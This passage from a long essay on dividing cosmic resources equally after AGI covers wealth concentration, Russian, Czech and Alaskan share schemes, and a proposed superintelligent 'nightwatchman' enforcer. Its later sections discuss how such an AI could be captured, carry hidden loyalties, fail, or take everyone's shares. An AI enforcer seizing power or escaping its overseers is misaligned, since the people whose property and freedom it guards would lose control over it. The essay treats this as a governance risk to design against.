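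Owners may also sell because they don't know what their property is worth. If ten people each own a galaxy, and their guesses about its value range from $1,000 to $1 million, those with the lowest guesses will sell to those with the highest. This happens even if the average guess is right. Many Russians sold their shares in former state companies cheaply in the 1990s, even though a Russian factory was much easier to value than a galaxy.

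### Saving at different rates

Small differences in saving are enough to undo an equal start if they last. Suppose everyone starts with equal holdings and earns 6% a year on them, but half the population spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other half spends 2%. The first half's holdings grow at 5% a year and the second half's at 4%.

| Years | Savers' holdings, as a multiple of the others' | Share of all wealth held by the others |
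|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 300 | 18 | 5% |
| 1,000 | About 14,000 | 0.007% |

Today, heirs often divide or squander a fortune before such a gap gets very large. If an owner lived for a thousand years, no heirs would inherit the fortune during that time.

No economy could grow this fast for 1,000 years, however. On Shulman's figures, an economy that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth would need all the solar energy in the rest of the solar system after about 440 years of 5% growth. The gap could still widen after growth stopped, because savers could buy assets from people who spent more than they earned. But someone who lived on the income from a star and never sold it would keep the star, no matter how much other people saved.

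A modest tax would also limit the gap. If the government took 1% of everyone's wealth at the end of each year and divided the money equally, the savers would never have more than about 2.3 times as much as the others, provided the tax didn't change how much people saved. As the savers got further ahead, they would pay increasingly more in tax than they got back, until the difference cancelled out their faster growth.

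As Weltman notes, a government could use small yearly taxes to aim for rough equality over people's lifetimes, instead of exact equality as soon as the basketball season ends. This weakens Nozick's argument considerably, because nobody would have to ban a contract or undo a sale. A defender of Nozick can still object to the tax itself, but would find it much harder to call the tax constant interference.

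### Losing fair bets

People with the same talent and habits can still end up with unequal wealth through luck. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, study this with the *yard-sale model*, in which pairs of people meet at random and trade. A trade shifts wealth between them only if one pays too much. The amount shifted is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, and a fair coin decides who gains.

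Suppose two people start with 100 units each and stake 20% of the poorer person's wealth on each toss. After one toss they have 120 and 80, so the next stake is 16. If the person who lost the first toss wins the second, that person has 96 and the other has 104, even though each has won once. While one person remains poorer, each win multiplies that person's wealth by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8, so a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.96. Someone who has 80 units, and then wins 50 tosses and loses 50 without ever catching up, is left with about 10.

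Each toss is still fair, because the poorer person is as likely to gain 16 units as to lose them. A few lucky people gain a lot, which keeps the average unchanged while the typical poorer trader loses wealth. The same 16 units are a much smaller share of the richer person's wealth, so the richer person can survive a longer run of losses. Boghosian and colleagues cite an earlier proof that inequality in this model never falls and one person eventually owns everything.

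How fast this happens depends on the stakes. If someone much poorer than their trading partners stakes 20% of their holding on each toss, that holding typically halves after 34 tosses. With a 1% stake, halving takes nearly 14,000 tosses. Owners who never risk much of their wealth on a single trade could therefore stay close to equal for a long time.

A flat tax on wealth, with the revenue paid out in equal shares, prevents the extreme outcome. Suppose average wealth is 100 units and the tax is 2%. Everyone receives 2 units, but someone with 10 units pays 0.2 and someone with 1,000 pays 20. In the model, wealth then settles into a stable distribution, which is more equal when the tax is higher.

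That changes if the rich are more likely to come out ahead in a trade. Boghosian and colleagues add an advantage that grows with the difference in wealth between the two traders. Once this advantage exceeds the tax, by the model's measure, a single person ends up with a sizeable fraction of all wealth despite the tax. If everyone had equally good AI advisers, people would rarely overpay and little wealth would be at stake in each trade. But if the rich could buy better advisers, their advantage might come to exceed a tax that once seemed sufficient.

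Distance could limit how far wealth concentrates. According to *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025), Börgers and Greengard have shown that when people trade only with their neighbours in a network, wealth concentrates locally in a broad class of these models, and no two wealthy people are neighbours. Owners scattered among the stars might similarly end up with one magnate in each region, so wealth would still be far from equal, but no single owner would hold everything.

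The coin-toss model has no production, and its trades never benefit both sides, although mutual benefit is the usual reason for trading. The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022) that it is relevant as "a simple statistical model of wealth distributions". In Scientific American, Boghosian reports that a related model closely matches the distribution of household wealth in several developed countries. That match doesn't prove that luck produced the distribution, because inheritance or differences in saving might produce a similar one. But the coin-toss model does show that great inequality can arise even when people are equally talented and nobody cheats.

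### New people and new copies

Equal shares can also shrink as more people become entitled to them. Suppose every new person receives a full share, taken equally from everyone else's. Half of a population of eight billion stays the same size, and the other half doubles every 25 years. After a century, the growing half numbers 64 billion and holds 94% of the total, and each person's share has shrunk by a factor of 8.5.

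If one digital person's copies doubled every day, they would outnumber the other eight billion people after 33 days.

A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* warned that people could claim extra shares by cloning themselves, or by having many children, perhaps secretly, and making sure those children shared their aims. The author replied that clones could count as one person, and that forcibly shaping children would raise serious human rights concerns. But parents can also pass on their values to their children without force.

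The law could instead make parents provide each new share out of their own. If someone with one galaxy makes two copies, each of the three has a third of a galaxy, and nobody outside the family loses anything. But shares are no longer equal, and the copies are poorer than their neighbours because of a choice they didn't make. When some groups grow faster than others, a government can keep everyone's share equal or protect existing shares from dilution, but it can't do both.

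### Why the drift might be slow

A commenter on AI 2040 doubts that the rich could buy up everyone's claims. If each person receives roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Many owners would want to keep their claims, some because they want new life forms to worship them.

Whether the commenter is right depends on the price owners accept. Suppose all present wealth is worth 100 units and the claims are worth 10,000. Buyers who spent all 100 units would get only 1% of the claims at full value, but they would get all of them if owners accepted a hundredth of that value. The objection therefore holds only if owners roughly understand what their claims are worth and don't need money soon. Buyers could also get more claims by borrowing against those they had already bought.

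Some things on Earth can't be reproduced, such as old houses on the Mediterranean. If thousands of galaxy owners want the same few houses, the people who own them now could trade them for enormous holdings in space. Present wealth would then buy much more than its value in today's money suggests.

But trade doesn't have to concentrate ownership. When the company took the energy in space and the public took the energy on Earth, both got more of what they wanted and neither became richer at the other's expense. Forethought imagines a similar exchange across vast distances. Earl runs "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, for Andy, who owns resources elsewhere and is supposed to do something for Earl in return. Each can keep their own territory and still promote the other's aims.

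But Andy can cheat, and Earl may have been running hedonium for two million years by the time he finds out. News of the fraud may take even longer to reach Andy's other partners. Exchanges like this would make equal holdings more valuable to both sides, but only among owners who trust each other or can check on each other.

### Does it matter if everyone is rich?

Suppose the equal start erodes, and some people end up with 1,000 galaxies while others have one. Scott Alexander thinks ordinary people would be fine even in a much more unequal future. The post *on owning galaxies*, whose author doubts that property rights will survive AGI, makes fun of worrying about an "underclass owning mere continents or major planets".

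The July 2026 critic of AI 2040's epilogue disagrees, arguing that the years of life a person can have increase almost in proportion to their resources. On Shulman's figures, one second of the Sun's output, about 4 × 10²⁶ joules, could power a mind as efficient as a human brain for around 600 quadrillion years if stored without loss. That is more than 40 million times the age of the universe, and a galaxy has about 100 billion stars.

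The owner of a single galaxy would therefore not run short of energy in any ordinary sense. A thousand times more energy would matter to someone who wanted a vastly larger mind, or who valued the last quadrillion years of life as much as the first hundred. Perhaps people would come to want these things, but we have no evidence from lives that long.

A familiar argument for moving money from rich to poor is that the poor get more out of it. That argument fails for galaxies if the critic is right that each one provides the same number of equally good years, because moving a galaxy from a rich person to a poor one would add to one life exactly what it takes from the other. The critic's case then has to rest on fairness, and the post does argue that it would be unfair for some people to die 1,000 times sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

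That complaint is weaker when the inequality grew out of equal shares. Someone who sold a galaxy to pay for a century of parties, knowing what it was worth, has little reason to resent the buyer. Someone who lost it through a run of bad luck has more reason for resentment, and so do the seller's children, who never had a choice.

The critic also points out that poor people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague, but still die because they are homeless or can't get treatment. This is not a strong argument against a guaranteed minimum, since a large enough one could pay for housing and medicine. But it is a reason to look at what the minimum buys, because the price of anything scarce will rise with the wealth of the richest bidders.

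The two sides disagree less than it seems. The critic would be grateful for the future in AI 2040 and ranks it above at least 95% of the outcomes that seem possible, but objects to calling its inequality acceptable. The critic warns that in politics, "a permanent underclass is fine if everyone is rich" may soon be used without the condition that everyone is rich.

The best reason to care about the gap is that great wealth brings power over other people, as Cohen argued about Chamberlain. A commenter on the critic's post argues that inequality beyond a certain point keeps growing, because the rich can pay for laws that make them richer. If that is right, a law guaranteeing everyone at least one galaxy might not last, because the owners of 1,000 galaxies would have the means and a motive to change it.

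## Deciding whether shares may be sold

To keep shares equal, a government could make them *inalienable*, so that people could use them but not transfer them. If shares are *tradable*, holders may sell, pledge or give them away. Nozick would call a ban on sales an interference with free choice. The practical questions are what a ban would protect people from and whether it would work. Russia, Czechoslovakia and Alaska have handed out shares in collective wealth, with different rules about selling them.

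### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles from a local savings bank. According to the Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, 144 million people received one, and the face value was about $25. According to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's *Privatizing Russia* (1993), the voucher cost 25 rubles, or about five cents, and its holder could sell it at once, hand it to an investment fund, or exchange it for shares when a state company came up for auction. It was due to expire at the end of 1993, but the government later extended the deadline to June 30, 1994.

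*Voucher privatization* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) reports that Russian vouchers were trading at 60% below face value within two months. The price fell as low as 3,600 rubles in the summer of 1993 and reached 42,000 in March 1994. In dollars, a voucher sold for less than $10 for most of the first half of 1993 and more than $20 that November.

Forethought writes that most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*, in The Moscow Times, reports a poll of 1,201 people shortly before the vouchers expired, which suggests that fewer did. In the poll, 30% had sold their voucher, 28% had used a fund, 18% had bought shares directly, 12% had given the voucher away and 12% planned to do nothing with it. Still, counting sales, funds and gifts, 70% had passed their voucher to somebody else.

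Control of the companies went mainly to their own managers and workers. In The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), an adviser to the programme recalls that managers got about a fifth of the shares in the big state companies and employees about 40%, while voucher auctions distributed only 22%. Two small surveys from 1993, covering 55 firms, found that managers and workers together held 61% and 70% of the shares on average. Workers mostly sided with their managers, and some signed over their votes through formal trusts.

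### How much of this was due to selling

The equal part of the programme covered about a fifth of the shares, so insiders would still have controlled most companies even if nobody had sold a voucher.

Consumer prices also rose about 25-fold during 1992, which wiped out savings and left many families in urgent need of cash. Anyone who sold a voucher and kept the rubles soon had very little. Inflation didn't directly reduce the value of an unsold voucher, because it could still buy shares at whatever price the auction set.

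The weakness of shareholders' legal rights probably mattered more than either. Boycko and colleagues, who advised the Russian government, calculated that the auctions valued industrial giants at a few million dollars each and all of Russian industry at between $5 billion and $10 billion, or $35 to $70 per citizen. American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee and Russian ones about $100. Lower productivity might explain a tenfold gap. Boycko and colleagues attribute the rest to an expectation that managers, employees and the state would take nearly all the profits before outside shareholders received any. The voucher price doubled after President Yeltsin defeated a hostile parliament in October 1993, which fits that explanation. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had also supported rapid privatisation, but their later paper *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000)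 concludes that it invites massive self-dealing by managers in a country that lacks the institutions to control it.

A ban on sales would not have fixed this, because most people would have been left with shares that paid them almost nothing. The few who exchanged a voucher for shares in the gas company Gazprom and kept them eventually did very well.

The oligarchs' most notorious acquisitions came later and didn't involve vouchers. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) recounts how a handful of well-connected businessmen bought stakes in major companies through the "loans for shares" scheme of 1995–96. Banks lent the government money against the shares, the government didn't repay, and the banks then auctioned the shares. One bank obtained 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a huge metals producer, through a $170 million loan.

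Trading did concentrate the public's fifth. At the truck maker ZIL, seven large investors bought 28 of the 30 percentage points on offer. Boycko and colleagues count this in favour of tradable vouchers, because large shareholders have a reason to watch the managers and small ones don't. They add that poor people could get cash when they needed it, and that people traded vouchers even where it was illegal, at worse prices. These are serious arguments, but the hoped-for supervision was weak. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 funds collected 23% of all vouchers but ended up with an ownership stake only about a quarter as large. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 funds and found that they had little influence over companies run by insiders.

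### The Czech funds

Czechoslovakia began its first round in 1992. People paid about $35 for a booklet of points. They could bid the points for shares or give them to an investment fund in return for the fund's own shares, but they could not legally sell the points. In a later Czech survey, 57% of participants had put all their points into funds in the first round and 46% in the second. Several funds each gathered more than 10% of the total.

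The best-known fund group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, had no connection with the university and promised people ten times their fee. A Czech court convicted its founder, Viktor Kožený, of fraud in his absence. Czechs called it "tunnelling" when people stripped the assets of companies they ran.

Control therefore became concentrated even though nobody could sell a voucher. This concentration didn't depend much on people selling their shares later, since 53% of participants in the same survey had sold none. The two countries differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a rule that covers sales and not management contracts clearly misses much of how control becomes concentrated.

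### Shares that nobody may sell in Alaska

In December 1971, the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act put most of this into twelve regional corporations and some 200 village corporations. Roughly 80,000 people enrolled in the regional corporations. Each normally received 100 shares in their corporation and could not sell them for 20 years.

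As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and the land with them. In 1988 Congress amended the law so that the ban on selling shares continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. No regional corporation has done so, and the land has stayed under Native ownership for more than half a century.

The ban on selling shares hasn't guaranteed that they are worth much. Bering Straits, one of the regional corporations, filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Shareholders in a badly run corporation can vote against its directors but can't sell their shares, and no buyer can threaten to replace the directors. Children born after 1971 got no shares unless a relative gave or left them some. The 1988 amendments let corporations issue new shares to them, and several have, which dilutes the existing shares.

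The Alaska Permanent Fund, by contrast, pays residents a dividend without giving them shares. Voters created it in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 it has made a yearly payment to nearly every resident. Residents have nothing to sell, and they lose the payment if they move away. Nobody can buy up the fund, but residents can't defend the dividend as their property. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature has to approve the money each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled since 1982.

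### A ban on transfer

An effective ban has to cover more than sales. The Alaska Native law also prevents shareholders from pledging their shares, and creditors from seizing them, even in bankruptcy. It makes exceptions for inheritance, gifts to close relatives and court orders in divorce cases. American law likewise stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could restrict borrowing against a basic income in the same way, so that people don't impoverish their future selves.

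Leasing is the obvious way around a ban on selling shares. If a claim pays the same amount every year forever and people discount the future at 5% a year, a 99-year lease transfers 99.2% of its value, so a ban that allowed such leases would protect almost nothing. A ten-year lease transfers only 39%, which leaves the owner with most of the value, but a company won't build solar collectors that last 50 years on a site it may lose after ten.

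Owners could also promise privately to hand over each payment as it arrives and to vote as instructed, as Russian workers did with their votes. Courts can refuse to enforce such promises, but then buyers will pay less because they have to trust the seller. If a buyer thinks there is an even chance that the owner will stop paying, the owner gets about half of what the income is worth. A ban that people can evade therefore does the most harm to those desperate enough to sell anyway.

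A ban on selling shares also blocks good trades, such as the swap of energy in space for energy on Earth that benefited both the company and the public. A narrower rule might let people exchange one claim for another of similar value but not for cash. Someone would then have to judge whether two claims were similar in value, which would be hard if they were claims to stars that nobody had visited.

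### Waiting periods and caps

A waiting period stops people from selling in the first confused years, before there is a market price. Russia did nearly the opposite by putting an expiry date on its privatization vouchers, which forced people to decide within about 20 months. But a ten-year waiting period would not help someone who is dying or needs money for an operation.

Such a person might agree now to hand over the claim when the ban ends. If the claim will be worth $10,000 then, a buyer who wants a 10% yearly return will offer about $3,900 today. The law would therefore have to void promises made during the waiting period as well as sales. It would also have to decide what happens when the period ends. Alaska's approach, which continues the ban unless the owners vote otherwise, seems better than letting everyone sell at once.

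Forethought suggests limiting how much people can commit in early deals, for example to 10% of their eventual claim, so that even foolish deals would leave them with 90%. The limit must apply to the original claim, because someone who could sell 10% of what remained each year would have less than a tenth left after 22 years.

The cap also shrinks useful insurance. Annie agreed to give Bob 8 units if there was no boom, in return for 30 if there was. With a 10% cap, she could promise only 1 of her 10 units. If Bob promised a proportional 3.75 units in return, her average gain would fall from 11 units to about 1.4, and the deal's value to him would fall from 3.9 units to 0.9.

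Limiting how much each person may sell also wouldn't stop one buyer from amassing a huge share. Someone who bought a tenth of each of eight billion people's claims would own as much as 800 million people started with. Forethought's other version limits how much any one person may own. This addresses the problem directly, but buyers could get around it by putting shares in the names of relatives, companies or paid strangers.

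### Checking sellers and undoing bad deals

Forethought also considers allowing only people who pass a rigorous test of understanding to make such deals. This would protect some people from signing away things they can't picture, but it would exclude others who know they need money and do badly in tests. Buyers would also coach sellers to pass. Forethought notes that people already disagree about how strict the requirements for consent to euthanasia or organ donation should be.

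A test can't check whether people know what shares are worth if nobody knows, which may have been the case in Russia's auctions. Investors could make a sophisticated bid that named a maximum price, but fewer than 2% of bidders did, and large investors mostly didn't. Boycko and colleagues thought that even the large investors had no idea what the companies were worth.

Whoever decides whether to void a deal afterwards can use what has been learned since it was made. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or on grossly unfair terms, but not from contracts that were merely unwise. Forethought would allow broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model cancel a deal that was unwise when they made it. The model would have to distinguish a bad decision from a sensible one that turned out badly.

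Voiding too many sales would stop sensible trade. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 to its owner and $25,000 to a buyer. If the buyer sees more than a 60% chance of later losing the claim without a refund, they would pay less than $10,000, and the owner wouldn't sell. A refund would reduce that problem, but only if the seller still had the money. Buyers could also quickly resell the claim to someone who had done nothing wrong. Russia's largest exchange handled 60,000 to 100,000 vouchers on a busy day, and reversing those sales years later would have been unworkable.

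### Releasing resources in stages

If a government releases a tenth of the resources at a time, a person who sells the first portion for a hundredth of its value loses 9.9% of the eventual total and can make a better deal next time. But nobody can use the resources until they are released, and large projects may have to wait for several portions.

People might try to sell later portions in advance. Forethought points out that in most common-law countries people generally can't assign income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so existing law would obstruct this. But the winners of one round can lobby to change the rules of the next. Russia's vouchers covered few of its most valuable natural-resource companies. After the vouchers expired in 1994, the government switched to selling shares for cash, which ordinary people didn't have. Staged release therefore needs a commitment that later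 portions will be divided as equally as the first.

No single tool is enough, so the most defensible policy is probably to permanently ban people from transferring the part of their claim they need to live on, and let them trade the rest once they have some idea of its value. Some people could still build large fortunes, but no one could lose everything in a bad decade.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

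A very low price, such as $2,000 for a claim that pays $1,000 a year, is an early warning that either the owners are desperate or buyers doubt that the payments will continue. A ban on sales might help if the owners are desperate, but it would be useless if buyers doubt the payments. Sales that bunch together after a price shock, or come mainly from the poorest owners, suggest desperation. A price that jumps with political news, as Russia's did, suggests that buyers doubt the payments will last.

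The official register can still show equal shares long after ownership has changed in practice. Inspectors would need to check whether many owners were forwarding their payments to the same account or giving the same person their proxy.

Obstacles to selling are also a bad sign. *Sellers of Shares to Voucher Funds* describes a survey in which 43.5% of Russian funds said that managers prevented workers from selling their shares, and 27.8% reported trouble getting managers to register transfers. A restriction meant to protect small owners may instead protect the company's managers. In the voucher programme's last month, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* described unlicensed funds whose directors had vanished with the money, and investors still waiting for promised dividends.

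In a scheme like Alaska's, residents have no shares to sell, but politicians can still pay them less than the dividend formula prescribes. The first year this happens and nobody can make the politicians pay the rest shows that the dividend now depends on what they choose to give each year.

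## Whether equal shares need an overwhelmingly powerful enforcer

When Alaska's government halved residents' annual dividend in 2016, they had no way to make it pay the rest. An agreement to divide resources among countries or giant companies could fail in the same way. If one party can take more than its share, its promise not to may be worthless unless something stronger can stop it. This is an old argument for government, but the distances between stars change how it applies.

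### Hobbes's argument

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argues that people with no common power over them have no property. Each person has only what they can get, for as long as they can keep it. Everyone would gain from an agreement to stop taking things, but whoever keeps it first can be robbed by the others, because nothing forces them to keep it too. He writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." His remedy is for everyone to hand their strength to one ruler or assembly, which can make the punishment for breaking a promise greater than the gain.

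Hobbes imagines a "fool" who asks why anyone should keep a promise if breaking it would bring enough power to ignore everybody else. A company or country close to a decisive strategic advantage could ask the same thing. Hobbes answers that nobody can count on succeeding this way, and that people who break promises lose the allies they need to survive. This answer relies on people being roughly equal in strength, which Hobbes believes they are because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. It is much less convincing for a company whose machines do its work and guard its sites.

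AGI could therefore make an enforcer more necessary but harder to create. In Hobbes's account, the strong accept a ruler because they are vulnerable too. A company that nobody can hurt has no such reason, so the parties would have to set up the enforcer before any of them becomes that powerful. Hobbes was less worried about kings, who keep their weapons pointed at one another, because he thought their subjects could still work and prosper.

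### Why punishment comes too late in space

In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, Phil Torres argues that police who take three weeks to respond to a robbery are not much use, and that an interstellar government would be far slower. The star Gliese 581 is 20.4 light-years away. If someone seized a neighbour's property there, Earth would find out 20 years later, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 82 years to arrive. By then, a thief whose holdings grew by 5% a year would be about 145 times as rich.

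The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia.

Distance also protects people. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that war between distant planets would be difficult and probably pointless, as it once was between Europe and the Americas. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects weapons so destructive that distance won't help much, but the essay argues that a weapon doesn't matter if nobody can deliver it. The Atlantic stopped protecting the Aztecs once Spanish ships could cross it, so this protection may depend on how well people can travel.

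Even if defending a star is much easier than attacking one, that helps only people who have already arrived. A thief who reaches a star before its legal owner can use the same advantage to keep the owner out. Equal claims on distant stars therefore need protection before anyone settles those stars.

### The nightwatchman proposal

In August 2026, Forethought proposed sending the enforcer along with the settlers, developing an idea from the supplement to AI 2040. The name "nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's term for a state that protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people, but does nothing else. The plan works as follows:

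1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. Launches may have to wait until people have agreed on its rules and know which dangers it must prevent.
2. The nightwatchman stays stronger than everyone else in its star system. To do this, it may have to monitor heavy industry and make sure that no new superintelligence can interfere with it.
3. It enforces a short code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise, people govern themselves.
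4. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself. It also blocks launches that break any rules against wasting resources in a race for territory.
5. If people in different star systems want a binding contract, they can ask it to check that both sides comply. This would stop Andy from cheating Earl for two million years. It might also collect taxes for public goods.
6. Legitimate authorities can change the code, for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new danger.

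The nightwatchman has to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory, because a nightwatchman created later might never catch up with it. Forethought says that slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, could safely travel without a nightwatchman.

The proposal calls for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, should be far below one. With 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each star would produce 2 trillion failures. Forethought concedes that nobody can build anything this reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible.

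### What the plan would cost

A bad code could last forever. If the code is too broad or too hard to change, it could block moral and social progress, but if it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will find ways around it or rewrite it for their own purposes. The result of a vote on Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so settlements there and in the Milky Way would have different rules until it arrived. Eventually, the expansion of the universe will prevent updates from reaching the most distant settlements.

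One commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests testing the rules before anyone leaves the solar system. People could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what goes wrong, and repeat, instead of giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. This would expose some mistakes while people could still fix them, though not those that appear only at great distances.

Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every star system uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them have a flawed nightwatchman. If they use ten designs whose chances of a flaw are independent, the designs will almost certainly not all be flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 10%. Variety therefore helps if a failure means stolen property in one region, but it is dangerous if one rogue star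 system could destroy everything.

Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system and check how people use computing power. It acknowledges that this surveillance would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. It also says that nobody should trust a present-day government with such power, and that it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

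That code doesn't make shares equal. A nightwatchman would protect one person's title to a billion galaxies just as firmly as everyone else's title to two or three. People who want equal shares would have to divide the claims equally first, and then decide how much equality to preserve.

### How much force each guarantee needs

Someone who asks for "equal shares" may want a guaranteed minimum, an equal start or permanent equality. These goals require an enforcer to do very different things.

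| Guarantee | What the enforcer must watch | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum for everyone | Who has fallen below it, and who counts as a person | Protect the minimum and top up anyone who falls below it |
| Equality at the start | Launches, and who is taking which resources | Stop anyone from taking resources early, and prevent theft afterwards |
| Equality for ever | All of that, plus sales, loans, leases, private promises, saving and copying | Block or undo transfers, and keep redistributing |

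Guaranteeing a minimum share may not require an overwhelmingly powerful enforcer. Suppose a company could take all of an economy's 10,000 units, but the law guarantees the public 100. If the company expects to be caught half the time, a penalty of more than 200 units makes the theft unprofitable on average. An enforcer that could reliably destroy a little over 2% of the company's property would be enough, even if it could never defeat the company. If the law guaranteed the public 5,000 units, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000, which is everything the company would own after the theft. The enforcer would then have to catch more thefts or prevent them by force.

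An equal start requires overwhelming force, but perhaps only in the solar system. All the probes will launch from there, so whoever controls launches can stop anyone from claiming stars early. After that, the enforcer has to protect stars whose owners haven't arrived, but it doesn't have to stop owners from later selling what they own, even for frivolous reasons. If defence is easier than attack, the enforcer could also do less once the owners have settled in.

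Permanent equality requires by far the most surveillance. An enforcer might have to read private messages to catch people who secretly promise to hand over the income from their shares. Even a perfectly enforced ban on such deals wouldn't keep wealth equal, because some people would save more than others or make copies of themselves.

Redistribution between stars would also rely on old information. If one star system's wealth grows at 5% a year and another's at 4%, the ratio of their wealth grows by about 21% in the 20 years a message takes to travel between them. A local nightwatchman could still stop anyone from taking a second star, so equal holdings of stars would be much easier to enforce than equal wealth.

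An enforcer might need less power to keep shares permanently equal than to control owners whose fortunes can grow. If eight billion people each own 2.5 galaxies, an enforcer with 1,000 galaxies has 400 times the resources of any one owner, although it holds only a twenty-millionth of the total. If one person later acquires half of all galaxies, the enforcer needs about 10 billion to match that person. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* warns that extreme inequality feeds on itself and argues that only a fairly equal society can keep its commitment to prevent it. But an enforcer with a small share of the total could still lose to a large group of owners acting together.

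### Who controls the enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to guarantee everyone's share could also take those shares away. Mohseni makes the related point that binding institutions shift the problem of making AI care about people onto whatever enforces the rules.

Hobbes accepted that the law could not restrain the ruler he argued for, because a ruler can repeal any law that binds him: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he thought even the most oppressive government was better than civil war. But the rulers he knew needed people to fight for them and pay taxes, whereas an AI enforcer with its own machines might not need anyone.

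People would also compete to control the enforcer. In the two-power example, an agreement gives the United States and China 5,000 units each, but whoever captures the enforcer could get all 10,000. To a power that values every unit equally, a 10% chance of capturing it is worth an extra 500 units, 50 times what that power controls today. Forethought argues that a "world police" has never been feasible partly because capturing it would become the "highest-stakes game in town".

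One reply is to have the rivals design the enforcer together. Forethought imagines the United States and China building an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to enforce their agreement. Each country would have strong reason to search the design for hidden loyalties to the other. This is a good safeguard against one of them cheating, but it does little for the rest of the world, because the two could build an enforcer that they both trusted completely and that held everyone else's share at zero.

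Including more parties would help. In a model by Guimaraes and Sheedy (2010), rulers who share power among a larger group can credibly promise not to seize private investments. But sharing power also means sharing the income that comes with it, so taxes on capital end up inefficiently high. Voting rules create another problem. If nine governments control the enforcer and seven must approve its actions, any three can paralyse it. If only five must approve, those five could use it to seize the other four's shares. If all nine started with 100 units, each of the five would end up with 180.

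A second reply is to give the enforcer a narrow purpose that anyone can verify. This works best for simple rules, such as "no probe leaves without a nightwatchman". But a mathematical proof that software follows its instructions doesn't show that people chose the right instructions. A ban on astronomical suffering requires a decision about which minds can suffer, and a comment on the AI Futures Project's forum post notes that the supplement lists the nature of negative experiences among the unsolved problems. An enforcer that must settle such questions has a great deal of discretion. An enforcer that may act on only a few matters must still be able to look almost everywhere, so anyone who gained access to its records would learn a lot about everyone.

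An expiry date would limit how long people have to live with a bad enforcer. But Hobbes objects that rule by one judgement "for a limited time" isn't enough, because people's interests will divide them again afterwards. The division might even start before the enforcer's term ends, because if everyone knows that it will shut down in year 50, each party has a reason to spend the preceding years preparing to seize what it can in year 51.

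Forethought's version partly avoids this. Its nightwatchmen could shut down after people have settled every reachable star, ideally once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. Nobody could then attack another galaxy, and most of the people who will ever live might be born after the surveillance ended. But owners within the same galaxy could still attack one another, and nothing would prevent mass suffering. The shutdown would also come far too late to help anyone if a nightwatchman went wrong early on.

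The remaining reply is to have several enforcers that can stop one another. Hobbes would have expected them to go to war, since he thought any government without absolute power was prone to collapse. The history of England and the United States is evidence against him. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast, 1995) argues that thriving markets need a state that can't simply confiscate wealth, and that federalism, which divides power between levels of government, was critical to protecting markets in both countries. The United States did fight a civil war, but its divided government has lasted more than two centuries.

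Three AI enforcers might work similarly if each were stronger than any owner but weaker than the other two together. No single enforcer could then take everyone's shares, though two could by joining forces. People's shares would be safe only as long as the three stayed roughly equal and at least two were willing to stop the third.

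## Keeping the division by a balance among the parties

No higher authority oversees the three AI enforcers in that example. Each one behaves because the other two would stop it if it didn't. Similarly, the parties to a division might not need an enforcer if each would lose more by cheating than it could gain.

### When keeping the deal pays

Suppose two equally strong powers split 100 units of resources a year, 50 each. A power that cheats gets 80 units in the first year, before the other can react. The deal then collapses, and each gets 20 units in every later year because the conflict uses up the rest.

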